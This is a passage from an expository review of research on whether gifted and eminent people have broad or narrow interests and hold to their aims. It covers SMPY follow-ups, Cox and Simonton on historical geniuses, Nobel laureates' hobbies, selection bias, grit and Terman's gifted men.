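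In *Multipotential abilities and vocational interests in gifted adolescents*, Milgram and Hong (1999) looked for high scores as well as flat profiles. They tested verbal, mathematical and mechanical ability in two samples of gifted pupils, of 322 and 217, in their last year of high school. They assessed interest in science, various kinds of social work and the arts from the pupils' activities and achievements outside school. Very few pupils had profiles that were both high and flat, and a very large proportion were stronger in some abilities and interests than in others.

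This independently supports the 1996 result, and it comes from behaviour instead of a questionnaire on which pupils can tick "like" without giving anything up. But activities take time, so a girl who spends every evening in a laboratory can't also run a youth club and rehearse a play, even if she would love to. Measures of achievement make this problem worse, because real accomplishment in one area usually takes most of a teenager's spare hours. Milgram and Hong's method is good at finding what gifted pupils have committed themselves to, but it will miss some of what they would like to do. As with the SMPY study, only a comparison group of average pupils could show whether such commitment is more common among the gifted.

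A counsellor could also reply that multipotentiality never required equal scores. Choosing a career is hard for pupils who are good enough for many careers, and they can be good enough with a very uneven profile. The SMPY data support this quite well. The boys in the 1999 analysis had an average verbal score of 445, far below their average in maths. The entry requirements for Cohort 1, 370 in verbal or 390 in maths, matched the average scores of high-school girls at the time. Even in their weaker subject, then, the boys at 13 were already well ahead of girls several years older. Lubinski and Benbow accept that their most gifted participants could pursue any career they wished.

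So the counsellors seem to be right that very able teenagers have many options, but most of these teenagers probably don't like their options equally. Having many options can look like having broad interests. A pupil who is good at chemistry, Latin and debating will hear from three teachers that she ought to continue, and may well tell her counsellor that she is torn.

### Ability tilt and choice of field

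Ability tilt is the difference between a person's levels of two abilities, usually mathematical and verbal. Someone with a verbal tilt may still be better at maths than almost everyone else. If gifted people were fully multipotential, their tilt at 13 should predict little about what they did as adults, because they would be equally inclined to do anything.

Whether gifted adolescents are better at verbal reasoning or maths predicts their later field to some extent, even among the most able. Lubinski and Benbow describe a study that followed 320 SMPY participants and 259 people from a similar programme at Duke University for about three decades. All had been in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal ability at 13. Those whose creative work was mainly literary or verbal had tended to be better at verbal reasoning, and those who contributed to science, technology, engineering or mathematics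 (STEM) had tended to be better at maths.

Achter and colleagues tried to predict whether their 432 participants would finish a degree in maths and science, in humanities, or in something else by about age 23. Values measured at 13 predicted the degree group better than SAT scores at the same age. Values explained 21% of the variance between the groups, SAT scores explained 10%, and the two together explained 23%. Because the children's values predicted degrees they finished about ten years later, this is fairly good evidence that gifted children already have definite preferences at 13.

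The predictions for individuals were less impressive. Using both abilities and values, Achter and colleagues put 60% of the participants in the right group, compared with 54% using abilities alone. They could have got 53% right by guessing maths and science, the most common choice, for everyone. The method correctly identified only 12 of the 67 humanities graduates. They suggest, reasonably, that it would have done better if SMPY had not recruited so many children for their ability in maths.

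Spatial ability improves the picture. Lubinski and Benbow report on 563 participants who took spatial tests as well as the SAT in the late 1970s. By the age of 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication, and the researchers sorted these people into four kinds of creative output:

| Creative output by age 48 | People |
| --- | --- |
| Publications in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences | 27 |
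| Publications in biology or medicine | 35 |
| Publications in STEM | 65 |
| Patents only | 33 |

The two SAT scores at age 13 explained 10.5% of the variance between these four groups, and spatial ability explained another 7.5%. That is a lot for tests taken 35 years earlier, but the remaining 82% comes from interests, opportunities, luck and everything else.

People with publications in STEM tended to have high mathematical, spatial and verbal ability. Their profiles were close to the even one that the counsellors describe, yet the researchers could still put their work in one category. Evidently a person can have abilities that would suit several fields and use all of them in one. An astrophysicist, for example, may need mathematical ability for the theory, spatial ability for the geometry and verbal ability for the grant applications.

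None of these studies can show that gifted people have narrow interests, because each study puts every person in a single category. A student who loves music and physics equally will usually still finish one main degree. Universities and employers reward specialisation whatever people's interests are, and tilt can determine which speciality someone takes up without affecting how many other things they enjoy.

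### How many did more than one thing

Of the 160 people in the table of creative output, 32 had both publications and patents, and the researchers counted them under their publications. These 32 were 20% of those with any creative output and just under 6% of the original 563.

Of the 563 people, 127 had publications and 65 had patents. If publishing and patenting were unrelated, about 15 people would have done both, and the actual number is more than twice that. But publications and patents are kinds of output, not fields. A chemist who discovers a catalyst can publish a paper about it and also patent it. The overlap suggests that productive people produce more than one kind of output, but it may include very few who worked on two unrelated subjects. It may also miss some who did, since someone who published in both law and mathematics but had no patent would not be counted.

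Lubinski and Benbow also list some of the most remarkable achievements of the two groups of profoundly gifted people, including 43 patents, 500 musical productions, more than ten cases argued before the US Supreme Court, and an income of over $100,000 a year from professional poker. The achievements vary widely across the groups, but each belongs to a different person, so the list is compatible with each person having excelled at only one thing.

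A separate part of SMPY followed people who had already specialised. *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) covers 714 students surveyed in 1992, near the start of their doctorates at leading American STEM departments, and identifies which of them had become STEM leaders 25 years later, such as full professors at research universities or chief executives. According to Lubinski and Benbow, the future leaders had been more interested in STEM and less interested in other subjects than the other students. They also preferred to work longer hours and did so. The differences in interests, values and personality were small to medium.

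Here narrower interests go with greater success among people who are all very able, which does not show that greater ability narrows interests. The definition of success also favoured people with narrow interests, because a student who left physics and became a celebrated novelist would have counted as a non-leader. A fairer test of whether broad interests hold people back would count distinction in any field.

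In the same project, people with similar mathematical gifts differed in the breadth of their interests. McCabe and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of these doctoral students with people in their mid-twenties who had been in the top 1% in maths as young adolescents. The gifted women had similar levels of mathematical and verbal ability, more balanced interests and values, and favourite courses that ranged from the humanities to science. The gifted men and the doctoral students of both sexes were more focused on STEM. The gifted women were just as impressive intellectually, so a difference in ability can't simply explain their broader interests. Sex alone doesn't explain them either, because the female doctoral students also had the narrower pattern. Part of the explanation is that people who choose a STEM doctorate are bound to be unusually keen on STEM.

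SMPY's follow-ups in midlife have mostly concerned careers, incomes, families and well-being. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Gifted Men and Women Define Success Differently, 40-Year Study Shows*, Lubinski describes the participants as making creative contributions, leading their professions, earning high incomes and being pleased with their lives. Lubinski (2026) lists newer work on similar topics, including a 2025 paper on how participants as adults view their education, and papers in preparation on how parenthood affects income and on what exceptionally able people do for their communities.

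The next survey of the participants from the 1970s could be more informative about the breadth of their interests, because many of them will have retired or be about to. Benbow and Lubinski (2026), in *Study Updates*, told them to expect a questionnaire in January 2027, about 15 years after the last one, when they will be roughly 60 to 68 years old. Until now, a mathematician might have worked long hours out of love for mathematics, a need for money or a wish for promotion. Mathematicians who keep proving theorems without a salary probably enjoy the work. If they instead drop the subject at once for painting and local politics, they may have had broader interests all along than their careers could show.

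## How many fields eminent creators pursue

Few gifted children become famous, so following them from the age of 13 reveals little about people at the very top of their fields. Other researchers have started with famous people and counted the fields they worked in. Biographies cover a whole life, including second careers and late hobbies that a questionnaire at 13 would miss.

These researchers choose people for their eminence, which is a lasting reputation for achievement. Eminence depends on effort, patronage, timing and the tastes of later generations as well as intelligence, and many people with very high test scores never become eminent. Finding that eminent people are versatile therefore shows nothing about intelligence unless someone has measured their intelligence too.

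### Cox's 301 historical figures

Cox (1926), in *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses*, estimated how well eminent people from history would have done on intelligence tests as children. She took her subjects from the top of a ranking of eminent people by the psychologist James McKeen Cattell, and several raters estimated each person's IQ from the biographical record. According to *Versatility in Genius*, a history of research on versatility, the sample had 301 people born between 1450 and 1850, including 192 creators, such as artists and scientists, and 109 leaders.

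In 1931 Ralph White used Cox's sample to study versatility. He rated people on 23 fields other than the one that had made them famous, from −5 to +5, with 0 for an average college student. Positive scores were far more common than negative ones, but they may overstate these people's breadth because biographers rarely record what their subjects were bad at. About three-quarters of the ratings concerned ability, so they mostly show what these people could do and only sometimes what they cared about.

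Their extra fields were often close to their main one. White's fields fell into four clusters: scientific, literary, scholastic and administrative. The literary cluster contained poetry, novels and drama, so a poet who also writes plays is only modestly broad. Soldiers, artists and musicians were significantly less versatile than the others.

In 1976, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton devised a simpler score. He gave people 1 point for each domain beyond their main one in which they achieved something, out of ten possible, and half a point for each extra accomplishment within their main domain. Michelangelo, who was mainly a sculptor, scores 2. He gets 1 point for his poetry, which counts as literature, and half a point each for painting and architecture, which count as art, as sculpture does. The average for Cox's sample was 0.61, slightly more than the half point given for one extra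 accomplishment within the main domain.

Simonton's score counts only achievements, so a low score doesn't show that a person had narrow interests. For example, painting regularly for forty years without producing notable work would not raise a person's score.

Versatility correlated at .29 to .30 with estimated IQ, .23 with eminence and .14 with formal education. Only the correlation with IQ bears directly on whether more able people pursue a broader range of fields. It is modest, though more than twice the typical correlation of about .12 between tested ability and overall level of interest in school pupils. If two people's estimated IQs differed by one standard deviation, their versatility scores would differ by about 0.23 points on average, less than half of what Michelangelo gets for painting.

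Even this figure may be partly circular. Suppose a biographer reports that a boy wrote Latin verse at seven, built clocks at nine and composed a mass at twelve. A rater will probably give the boy a higher IQ than if the biographer had mentioned only the clocks. The boy is also more likely than most to score high on versatility as an adult, because some early talents turn into later achievements. Since the rater has already counted his breadth as a sign of intelligence, the rating method itself would produce some correlation between the two.

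The length of the record creates a similar problem. A long biography has room for both childhood feats and minor accomplishments, so people with long biographies will tend to get higher scores for both IQ and versatility. Cox believed that her subjects' true IQs were substantially higher than the estimates, and her correction only partly allowed for this. A cleaner test would be to show raters the evidence from a single school subject and check whether their IQ estimates still predicted versatility.

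Differences between occupations may also contribute to the correlation between IQ and versatility. Soldiers were among the least versatile people in White's study and had the lowest estimated IQs in Cox's. Pooling them with philosophers and scientists would produce a positive correlation even if brighter soldiers were no more versatile than duller ones.

Simonton found a strong relation between versatility and eminence among the 109 leaders, but among the 192 creators, working in more fields had at most a weak connection with a greater reputation. *Versatility in Genius* leaves the reason open, since Simonton didn't divide the leaders and creators into smaller groups. High office may help people achieve things in extra fields. A general who becomes president and then publishes his memoirs has three kinds of achievement, and he owes the second and third partly to the fame of the first, whereas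 a composer's fame rarely leads to political office.

### Specialists and polymaths in history

Frank Sulloway, a historian of science, studied a much larger sample, 2,259 scientists, for his book *Born to Rebel* (1996). *Versatility in Genius* reports that he measured their eminence with 15 indicators and found that it correlated at .24 with the number of scientific fields to which they had contributed significantly. The relation was J-shaped, with the most distinction going to scientists who specialised or worked in a great many fields, and relatively little to those who worked in a moderate number. Galileo, Kepler, Descartes and Newton are at the top of the curve.

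The linear upward trend accounts for about 6% of the variance in eminence. The bend accounts for only about 0.4%, which a study of 200 scientists would probably have been too small to detect. Sulloway's result is therefore weak support for advising a young chemist either to specialise completely or to take up five sciences.

Some of the upward trend may arise because contributing to more fields itself makes a scientist more eminent. A scientist who contributed to optics, mechanics and astronomy can appear in histories of all three. The count of fields also leaves out serious interests that produced no significant contribution to science, such as alchemy and biblical chronology, on which Newton spent decades.

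Cassandro (1998) classified 2,102 creators with entries in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, all born between 620 BCE and 1800, in seven domains from technology to musical composition. He found that 61% had achieved eminence in only one line of work, 15% in more than one within the same domain, and 24% in more than one domain.

So most eminent creators are in the encyclopaedia for one thing. But the 24% with lasting achievements in more than one domain is still a much higher share than we would expect if those achievements were unrelated, because so few people achieve anything lasting in even one. Something must carry over between domains. It could be intelligence, energy, education, money or fame. Fame could help because people will read a great sculptor's poems when they would never open a stonemason's.

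Cassandro and Simonton (2010) looked more closely at 67 authors in the *Great Books of the Western World*, a collection of classic texts. They counted each author's fields and abilities under five schemes, including Holland's six types, and applied each scheme both strictly and generously. The average across all ten counts was 1.83 per author. Yet each author's works covered, on average, more than half of the 102 themes in the collection's index. These authors evidently wrote about many subjects without having careers in them, so judging their versatility by their subject matter would overstate it.

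The two researchers also had raters judge 38 of the authors on openness to experience. The ratings had a reliability of only .47, probably because nearly all of these authors were very open and so varied little. If openness makes people versatile, the effect would be hard to detect in a sample of great authors.

### Scientists with artistic hobbies

Historical studies of versatility mostly count achievements, but Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist at Michigan State University, and his colleagues have counted hobbies, which are closer to interests. *Arts foster scientific success* (Root-Bernstein and colleagues, 2008) compares Nobel laureates in science with members of elite academies, the Royal Society in Britain and the National Academy of Sciences in the United States. It also includes the American public and members of the honour society Sigma Xi, who represent ordinary scientists.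 The table gives the ratios that Priceonomics, a data journalism website, reported from the paper.

| Group | Likelihood of an artistic or craft hobby, compared with ordinary scientists | Source of the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American public | About the same | Survey, 1982 |
| Ordinary scientists | 1 | Survey, 1936 |
| National Academy of Sciences | 1.7 times | Biographies, memoirs and obituaries |
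| Royal Society | 1.9 times | Biographies, memoirs and obituaries |
| Nobel laureates in science | 2.85 times | Biographies, memoirs and obituaries |

All the high ratios come from biographies, and the low ones from surveys. Root-Bernstein urged caution about this in Inside Science's *To Win a Nobel Prize in Science … Make Art?* (2018), because he had to compare data collected in different ways and at different times. The researchers had fairly strict rules for what counted. They ignored vague remarks, such as that someone had an avid interest in music, and left out collecting. But they included anyone who had painted, acted, composed or taken lessons in a craft at any time after starting college.

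A survey is likely to capture only the hobbies that people have when they answer it. If every scientist painted for ten years of a fifty-year adult life, complete biographies would show that they all painted, while a survey of current hobbies would show that only a fifth did. The scientists with biographies would then seem five times as likely to paint as the scientists surveyed, even though both groups painted equally.

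The comparison between laureates and academy members is more trustworthy, because the information about both comes from biographical sources. Laureates were about 1.5 times as likely as members of the Royal Society to have an artistic hobby, and about 1.7 times as likely as members of the National Academy. Some of this difference may still be due to longer biographies, since a Nobel prize gives people a reason to write about hobbies that a short obituary might leave out.

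The ratios also vary greatly with the type of hobby. Priceonomics reports that laureates were 12 times as likely as ordinary scientists to be writers. In a 2022 article quoted in Marcellus' *Nobel prizes most often go to researchers who defy specialization*, the Root-Bernsteins estimated that laureates were about nine times as likely to have training in crafts or fine arts. Large ratios are easiest to get when the hobby is rare among ordinary scientists. If 1% of ordinary scientists wrote poems or novels, a ratio of 12 would mean that 12% of laureates did and 88% did not.

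In *Polymathy Among Nobel Laureates As a Creative Strategy*, Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein (2022) drew on the biographies of all 773 people who won a Nobel prize between 1901 and 2008, including the prizes for literature, peace and economics. They sorted the laureates' interests into seven areas, such as crafts, sciences, sports and activities in nature. In both physics and medicine, twice as many laureates had lasting interests in at least two areas as in only one. In economics, the ratio was nineteen to one.

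However, they found no evidence about hobbies for about a fifth of the scientists. If two-thirds of the others had interests in at least two areas, and none of this fifth did, the share would fall from 67% to 53%, still a slim majority. The two-area threshold is also low if a scientist's own work counts as one of the seven areas, because a physicist who sails would then qualify.

The Root-Bernsteins argue that laureates deliberately use their breadth to be more creative. One example is Dorothy Hodgkin, who won the chemistry prize. As a child she learned to draw and paint the finds at her parents' archaeological digs, and by 18 she was illustrating their publications. The Root-Bernsteins believe her trained eye became one of her great strengths in X-ray crystallography, which she used to work out the structures of penicillin, vitamin D and insulin. If they are right, some laureates' hobbies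 may have served a scientific goal as well as being enjoyable.

They also point out that Nobel committees often favour work that combines fields. At least a quarter of the literature prizes up to 2008 went to people for writing in more than one genre. This weakens the case that breadth improves people's work, because a committee that favours combinations will choose people who work across fields whether or not doing so made their work better.

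None of these comparisons includes an intelligence test. Laureates and academy members are presumably nearly all very able, but nobody knows whether the laureates are more intelligent, so their extra hobbies aren't evidence about the effect of greater intelligence.

### Roe's scientists who lived for their work

Anne Roe, a clinical psychologist, by contrast got the impression that eminent scientists lived for their work and had few recreations. Around 1950 she interviewed and tested 64 leading American biologists, physicists and social scientists. Their recreations tended to be solitary, like fishing or walking.

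The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Roe described how her scientists lived, while Root-Bernstein and colleagues recorded whether a scientist had taken up an art or craft at any point in adult life. A physicist who works seven days a week and plays the cello for half an hour before bed fits both descriptions. Counting hobbies doesn't show how unevenly such people divide their time. Judged by their use of time, Roe's scientists were narrow, even if many of them had hobbies.

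Timing could explain some of the rest, since Roe met most of her scientists in mid-career, when they were running laboratories, while an obituary also covers retirement. Ordinary scientists of the same age may also have had few recreations, and without asking them it's hard to tell whether Roe's scientists had unusually few.

Inside Science describes a study of 38 scientists between 1958 and 1988, four of whom won Nobel prizes. Root-Bernstein, who took over the study, recalled that almost all of the least successful scientists thought they would be great if they worked 14 hours a day, while the great ones called themselves lazy. a2ru's *Top Scientific Work Correlated with Serious Arts and Crafts Engagement* (2013) reports that the less successful scientists in the researchers' data also tended to have fewer activities outside science, and kept them separate from their work.

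This contradicts Roe, as well as McCabe and colleagues' finding that future STEM leaders worked longer hours and had narrower interests. The study of 38 scientists is the weaker evidence, because its least successful third contains only about 13 people, and a laureate who claims to be lazy may be modest or comparing himself with someone who works constantly. McCabe and colleagues surveyed a far larger sample, long before anyone knew who would succeed. But a full professorship is much more common than a Nobel prize, and narrow interests may help people achieve one and not the other.

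### Early breadth and later specialisation

People could also pursue many fields when young and fewer by the time they succeed. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, review 19 datasets on 34,839 adults at the top of sport, science, classical music, chess and other professions. Among teenagers, the best performers have practised their own discipline more than their rivals and other disciplines less. Among adults at the highest levels, the best performers have practised their own discipline less than their rivals and other disciplines more.

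The best evidence comes from sport, because athletes compete under standard rules and keep records of their training. The review compares world-class adult athletes, such as Olympic medallists, with athletes who were among the best only in their own countries. The world-class athletes had started their main sport later, practised it less and progressed more slowly at first. On average, they had done two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence.

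The review found differences of similar size across domains. Early on, the very best had practised other disciplines more than the comparison groups had, by 0.51 standard deviations among athletes, 0.58 among scientists and 0.39 among composers. A difference of 0.58 means that a randomly chosen Nobel laureate would have more experience outside the main discipline than a randomly chosen scientist from the comparison groups about 66% of the time.

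The review compares 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. It also compares 510 laureates with 2,900 members of the Royal Society and the National Academy who never won a Nobel prize. This second comparison appears to use Root-Bernstein and colleagues' data from 2008. If so, the review has the same problem of unequal biographies, and its agreement with their findings is not independent support.

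The evidence on composers covers 911 operas by 59 people. An opera was more likely to have lasting success if its composer had already written many works across all genres, and less likely if the composer had written many operas of the same genre. Most of these men were full-time composers, so this is breadth within a single art. Simonton's score would add at most half a point for each extra kind of composition.

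Güllich and colleagues suggest three explanations. Trying several disciplines may help people find the one that suits them best, it may make them better learners, or it may protect them from burnout and injury. If the benefit comes from finding the right discipline, people can stop trying others once they find it. A swimmer who tried judo and rowing first may pursue no more disciplines at 25 than one who has swum since the age of four.

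Cognitive ability appears in only a small part of the review. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children in cognitive ability and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. They get this by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in either. Because the groups differ so much in size, the result would be 80% even if every one of the ablest children became a top earner:

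1 − (1% ÷ 5%) = 80%

If ability had nothing to do with earnings, the figure would be just over 99%. It suggests that ability at 12 predicts top earnings poorly, but much less dramatically than "99% different" implies. Similarly, the groups of athletes who compete internationally as juniors and as seniors are nearly 90% different, yet the juniors were about 49 times as likely as other athletes to compete internationally as adults.

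Critics of the review have focused on its claim that, among top adults, those with the best peak performance did worse when young. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asks whether the review conditions on a collider, a variable that two others both affect, and notes that short players seem to do well in today's NBA. Height and skill both help people get into the NBA, so a short man who gets in must be exceptionally skilled. Height may therefore look useless among NBA players, even though it helps enormously in getting into the league. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's version of the objection, that early and adult performance go together in the whole population and selecting the elite reverses the relation.

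Güllich and colleagues had anticipated a related objection about restricted range. They reply that a restricted range could not explain why early performance is negatively related to peak performance among the best adults. They are right that a restricted range on its own only shrinks a correlation towards zero. But selection on a collider can change the correlation's sign, so their reply doesn't refute the critics' argument.

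Whether selection did change the sign depends on how people got into the samples. If they got in only through adult performance, a straight-line relation between early and adult performance would weaken but stay positive, as a commenter pointed out in a forum thread about the review. The relation can reverse if early success also helped people to get in. For example, a former junior champion might keep a place on the national team after a late starter with the same results has lost funding and given up. The review's groups are mostly based on adult results, which counts in favour of its conclusion. But *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on selection in research on expertise, presents simulations and data from chess and athletics in which selection alone can weaken or reverse the effect of a predictor. The size of the change depends on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the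 researchers define the elite.

This matters most for the review's advice. Güllich and colleagues recommend that a youth football coach encourage players to do two sessions a week of another sport. To judge whether that would help, the coach needs to know what happened to everyone who took up football and played other sports, including those who never reached a national team. It isn't enough to know that world-class athletes may well have had more varied childhoods than national-class ones.

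### How selection can create or hide a link

Selection can distort the relation between ability and breadth. *Jumping to Conclusions* illustrates this kind of distortion with athletes. Height and jumping ability are uncorrelated in the general population, but people who are neither tall nor good at jumping mostly don't play competitive volleyball, so the two are correlated among players.

The table applies the volleyball example to eminence, with cognitive ability in place of height and breadth of interests in place of jumping. It shows two imaginary populations of 400 people. In both, someone with high ability and broad interests has a 40% chance of becoming eminent, someone with only one of these has a 30% chance, and someone with neither has a 10% chance. Real chances are far lower, but dividing all of these percentages by a thousand wouldn't change the comparison.

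| Type of person | No link: people | No link: eminent | Real link: people | Real link: eminent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High ability, broad | 100 | 40 | 120 | 48 |
| High ability, narrow | 100 | 30 | 80 | 24 |
| Average ability, broad | 100 | 30 | 80 | 24 |
| Average ability, narrow | 100 | 10 | 120 | 12 |

In the first population, half the people at each level of ability are broad, so ability is unrelated to breadth. Among the eminent, 57% of people with high ability are broad (40 of 70), compared with 75% of those with average ability (30 of 40). This difference arises because people of average ability seldom became eminent unless they were broad, but a researcher who studied only eminent people would wrongly conclude that intelligence makes people narrower.

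In the second population, 60% of people with high ability have broad interests, compared with 40% of those with average ability. Among the eminent, the share is 67% in both groups (48 of 72 with high ability and 24 of 36 with average ability), so selection has completely hidden the link between ability and breadth.

The distortion can also go the other way. Suppose people with both high ability and breadth have a 40% chance of eminence, and everyone else has a 10% chance. In the population with no link, 40 of the 50 eminent people with high ability (80%) would be broad, compared with 10 of the 20 with average ability (50%). A researcher would wrongly conclude that intelligence broadens people. Selection would create no false link if high ability doubled a person's chances and breadth doubled them again, giving a 40% chance to people with both, 20% to people with only one and 10% to people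 with neither.

Simonton's correlation of about .30 between versatility and estimated IQ comes from a sample that Cox chose entirely for eminence, so it could be too high or too low even if the IQ estimates were perfect. To find out which, researchers would need equally detailed records of people who were as able or as versatile as Cox's subjects but never became famous. Such records are rare because biographers seldom write about people who aren't famous.

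## Whether more intelligent people hold to one aim and choose consistently

The number of interests a person has doesn't show how long each one lasts or whether the person chooses consistently when interests conflict. Psychologists study persistence mostly with questionnaires and follow-ups, and economists study consistency by observing people's choices.

### Grit and test scores

The best-known measure of persistence is grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues defined in *Grit* (2007) as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. One part of their questionnaire, "perseverance of effort", covers working hard and recovering from setbacks. The other, "consistency of interests", covers whether a person's interests change from year to year and whether new projects distract them from old ones. This second part comes closer to what people mean by holding to one aim, but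 it doesn't measure how many aims someone has, so a woman who has bred sheep, played the organ and collected maps since she was twenty would score high on it.

Grit is almost unrelated to intelligence. Duckworth and her colleagues found no positive relation with IQ, and among 138 students at an Ivy League university, grittier students had slightly lower SAT scores (*r* = −.20). Admissions could explain the negative correlation, since a student who got in with a modest SAT score had probably worked unusually hard. Credé and colleagues later pooled 88 samples in *Much ado about grit* and found a correlation of .05 between grit and cognitive ability, a figure cited in *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale*. At that level, the more able of two randomly chosen people would be the grittier one about 52% of the time.

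*New wine in an old bottle?*, which compares grit with conscientiousness (being organised and hard-working), reports no significant correlation between fluid intelligence and either part of grit. The separate results matter because an overall score could hide a difference between the two parts, especially as Credé and colleagues found that they don't combine neatly into a single trait. The study gives no sign that better reasoners keep their interests longer than other people, or drop them sooner.

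These questionnaires can mislead because people judge themselves against those around them. A cadet at West Point, the American military academy, may think he gives up easily because his classmates are so persistent. If able people tend to be surrounded by persistent people, they will underrate their own persistence, and the true correlation could be higher than .05.

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied what 1,000 trainee truck drivers did rather than what they said about themselves. The drivers owed a large debt for their training, which their employer would cancel after twelve months' service, but more than half left within the first year. Drivers with better cognitive skills were more likely to stay, and these skills predicted early exits better than any other social, economic or personality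 measure in the data.

That link is much stronger than the one with grit, but the debt made staying a means of saving money. A driver who hated trucking but could work out the cost of leaving early would still have stayed for twelve months. To find out whether the abler drivers were more attached to the work itself, a researcher would have to see who resigned in the thirteenth month.

### Terman's most and least successful men

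In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following more than a thousand Californian schoolchildren whose IQs put them in about the top 1%. *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman and Oden, 1947) compares the 150 most successful men in the group with the 150 least successful, out of 730 with usable records in 1940. Three judges rated success by how far each man had made use of his intelligence. Many of the top group were professors, lawyers or doctors, while most of the bottom group held clerical, sales, skilled or semi-skilled jobs.

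The men, their wives and their parents also rated the men's personalities. Two of the traits that best separated the groups were perseverance and "integration toward goals", which seems to mean having definite aims and organising one's life around them. A lower rating means more of the trait. The last column of the table shows each gap between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores within them.

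| Measure | Most successful | Least successful | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Childhood IQ (Stanford-Binet) | 155.0 | 150.0 | 0.44 |
| Adult intelligence test, 1940 | 112.4 | 94.1 | 0.61 |
| Perseverance: own rating | 4.04 | 5.23 | 0.67 |
| Perseverance: wife's rating | 3.39 | 5.11 | 0.91 |
| Perseverance: parents' rating | 3.14 | 4.56 | 0.88 |
| Integration toward goals: own rating | 4.72 | 6.05 | 0.84 |
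| Integration toward goals: wife's rating | 4.21 | 5.36 | 0.67 |
| Integration toward goals: parents' rating | 3.87 | 5.48 | 1.04 |

The five-point IQ gap between the two groups is nearly half a standard deviation within a sample picked for high IQs, and the gap on the adult test was larger still. Among the men who had entered the study through a different test, however, the groups differed by less than one point. Terman and Oden concluded that, among people this intelligent, differences in success must come largely from non-intellectual factors. But the ratings separate the two groups only about one and a half times as well as the tests do.

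The ratings also date from 1940, when everyone knew how the men had turned out, so wives and parents may have judged a man's perseverance partly by his success. Some of the least successful men may have persisted at things the judges gave them little credit for. A few had chosen undemanding jobs and spent their free time on writing, or on scientific projects that Terman and Oden thought unpromising. Years of work on such a project would show persistence even if the project failed.

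Terman and Oden's comparison shows that men of fairly similar intelligence can differ greatly in how firmly they seem to pursue their goals, as one would expect if grit and ability are nearly unrelated. But because they sorted the men by success, the comparison can't show whether intelligence makes people persistent.

The comparison is more useful for judging whether persistent people have narrow interests. Terman and Oden noticed that some of the men drifted from job to job, and suspected that their interests might be too general to suit any one occupation. They tested this by counting the occupations in which each man's interests closely resembled those of people already doing the job. The successful men averaged 6.4 such occupations and the unsuccessful men 5.6, so the drifters did not appear to have broader interests. The count may overstate the breadth of the successful men's interests,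 because Terman and Oden chose occupations that they expected gifted men to have, and a man with professional tastes would match more of them.

The successful men also tended to have more hobbies, though. Of the successful men, 39% named three or more, compared with 28% of the unsuccessful men, and 26% named one or none, compared with 42%. When the men rated their interest in twelve areas, the successful group was more interested in politics, social life and literature, and the unsuccessful group was not reliably more interested in any of the twelve.

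So the men whom their families considered most set on their goals also had more interests outside work. Money and education may have produced some of these interests, since the successful men earned on average more than two and a half times as much as the others, and 90% of them had finished college, compared with 37% of the others. The groups had differed less consistently as boys. Those who later succeeded were more likely to have four or more collections (32% against 20%), but the others read more, with 37% reading at least 15 books a month, compared with 21%.

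Two decades earlier, Cox had also stressed persistence in her study of historical geniuses. She thought that someone with high but not the highest intelligence and the greatest persistence would achieve more than someone with the highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence. This may be true, but her sample can't show it, because she chose only eminent people, and that selection alone could make persistence look like a substitute for intelligence.

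### How well interests at 13 predict interests at 28

In *Stability of Vocational Interests Among the Intellectually Gifted From Adolescence to Adulthood*, Lubinski, Benbow and Ryan (1995) compared the answers 162 SMPY participants gave to an interest questionnaire at 13 and again at 28, so the results don't rely on people's opinions of their own constancy. For each of Holland's six themes, they correlated the participants' scores at the two ages, and the median of the six correlations was .46. They also correlated each person's six scores at 13 with the same person's six scores at 28, which shows whether the profile kept its shape. The median here was .57, but individuals ranged from .99 down to −.71, which is close to a complete reversal.

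At 28, 42% of the participants had the same favourite theme as at 13, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Another 33% had switched to a theme next to their old favourite on Holland's hexagon. The remaining quarter had moved further away (a change from science to sales would count). A gifted thirteen-year-old's interests are therefore a reasonable guide to their interests as an adult, but most of these children changed their favourite.

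Some themes were much more stable than others. The correlation was .52 for Social interests but only .21 for Investigative ones, which is surprising in a group of children chosen for their ability in subjects like maths. Lubinski and colleagues suggest that the Investigative correlation was low because nearly everyone in the group liked science, so the scores varied little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the scores at 13 had a standard deviation of 7.5 instead of the usual 10, and the standard correction for that raises .21 only to about .28.

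Judging whether gifted people's interests are unusually stable requires a comparison with other people's. Lubinski and colleagues cite a study in which Swanson and Hansen retested adults after 12 years. Across 29 scales (the six themes and 23 more specific scales), the median correlation within individuals was .60 for men and .58 for women, compared with .51 for the gifted group. The gifted group looks slightly less stable, but its members were only 13 at the first test and waited three years longer for the second, and either difference could account for the gap. Average 13-year-olds retested at 28 would make a much better comparison.

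Correlating a person's scores from two tests can also make people with broad interests look less stable than they are. Suppose a girl likes all six themes almost equally, with scores between 54 and 56. If each score moves by a point or two before the next test, the order of her themes could change completely and the correlation could easily be zero or negative, even though she likes everything about as much as before. A boy with one score of 75 and five around 40 could have the same small changes and get a correlation near 1. Some of the participants who appear to have changed most may simply have had flat profiles.

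As the group grew up, their average interest across the six themes rose slightly, from 47.7 to 48.7 for boys and from 48.0 to 48.6 for girls. Both sexes became keener on Artistic and Social activities and less keen on Conventional ones. All four averages are slightly below the questionnaire's norm of 50, so here, too, the gifted show no more interest than average.

### A test for contradictory choices

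Economists test whether people choose consistently by looking for choices that contradict each other. Suppose a woman spends €10 on fruit on Monday and another €10 on Tuesday, after the prices have changed overnight.

| Basket | Monday: apples €1, oranges €2 | Tuesday: apples €2, oranges €1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 apples and 4 oranges | €10 (she buys this) | €8 |
| 4 apples and 2 oranges | €8 | €10 (she buys this) |

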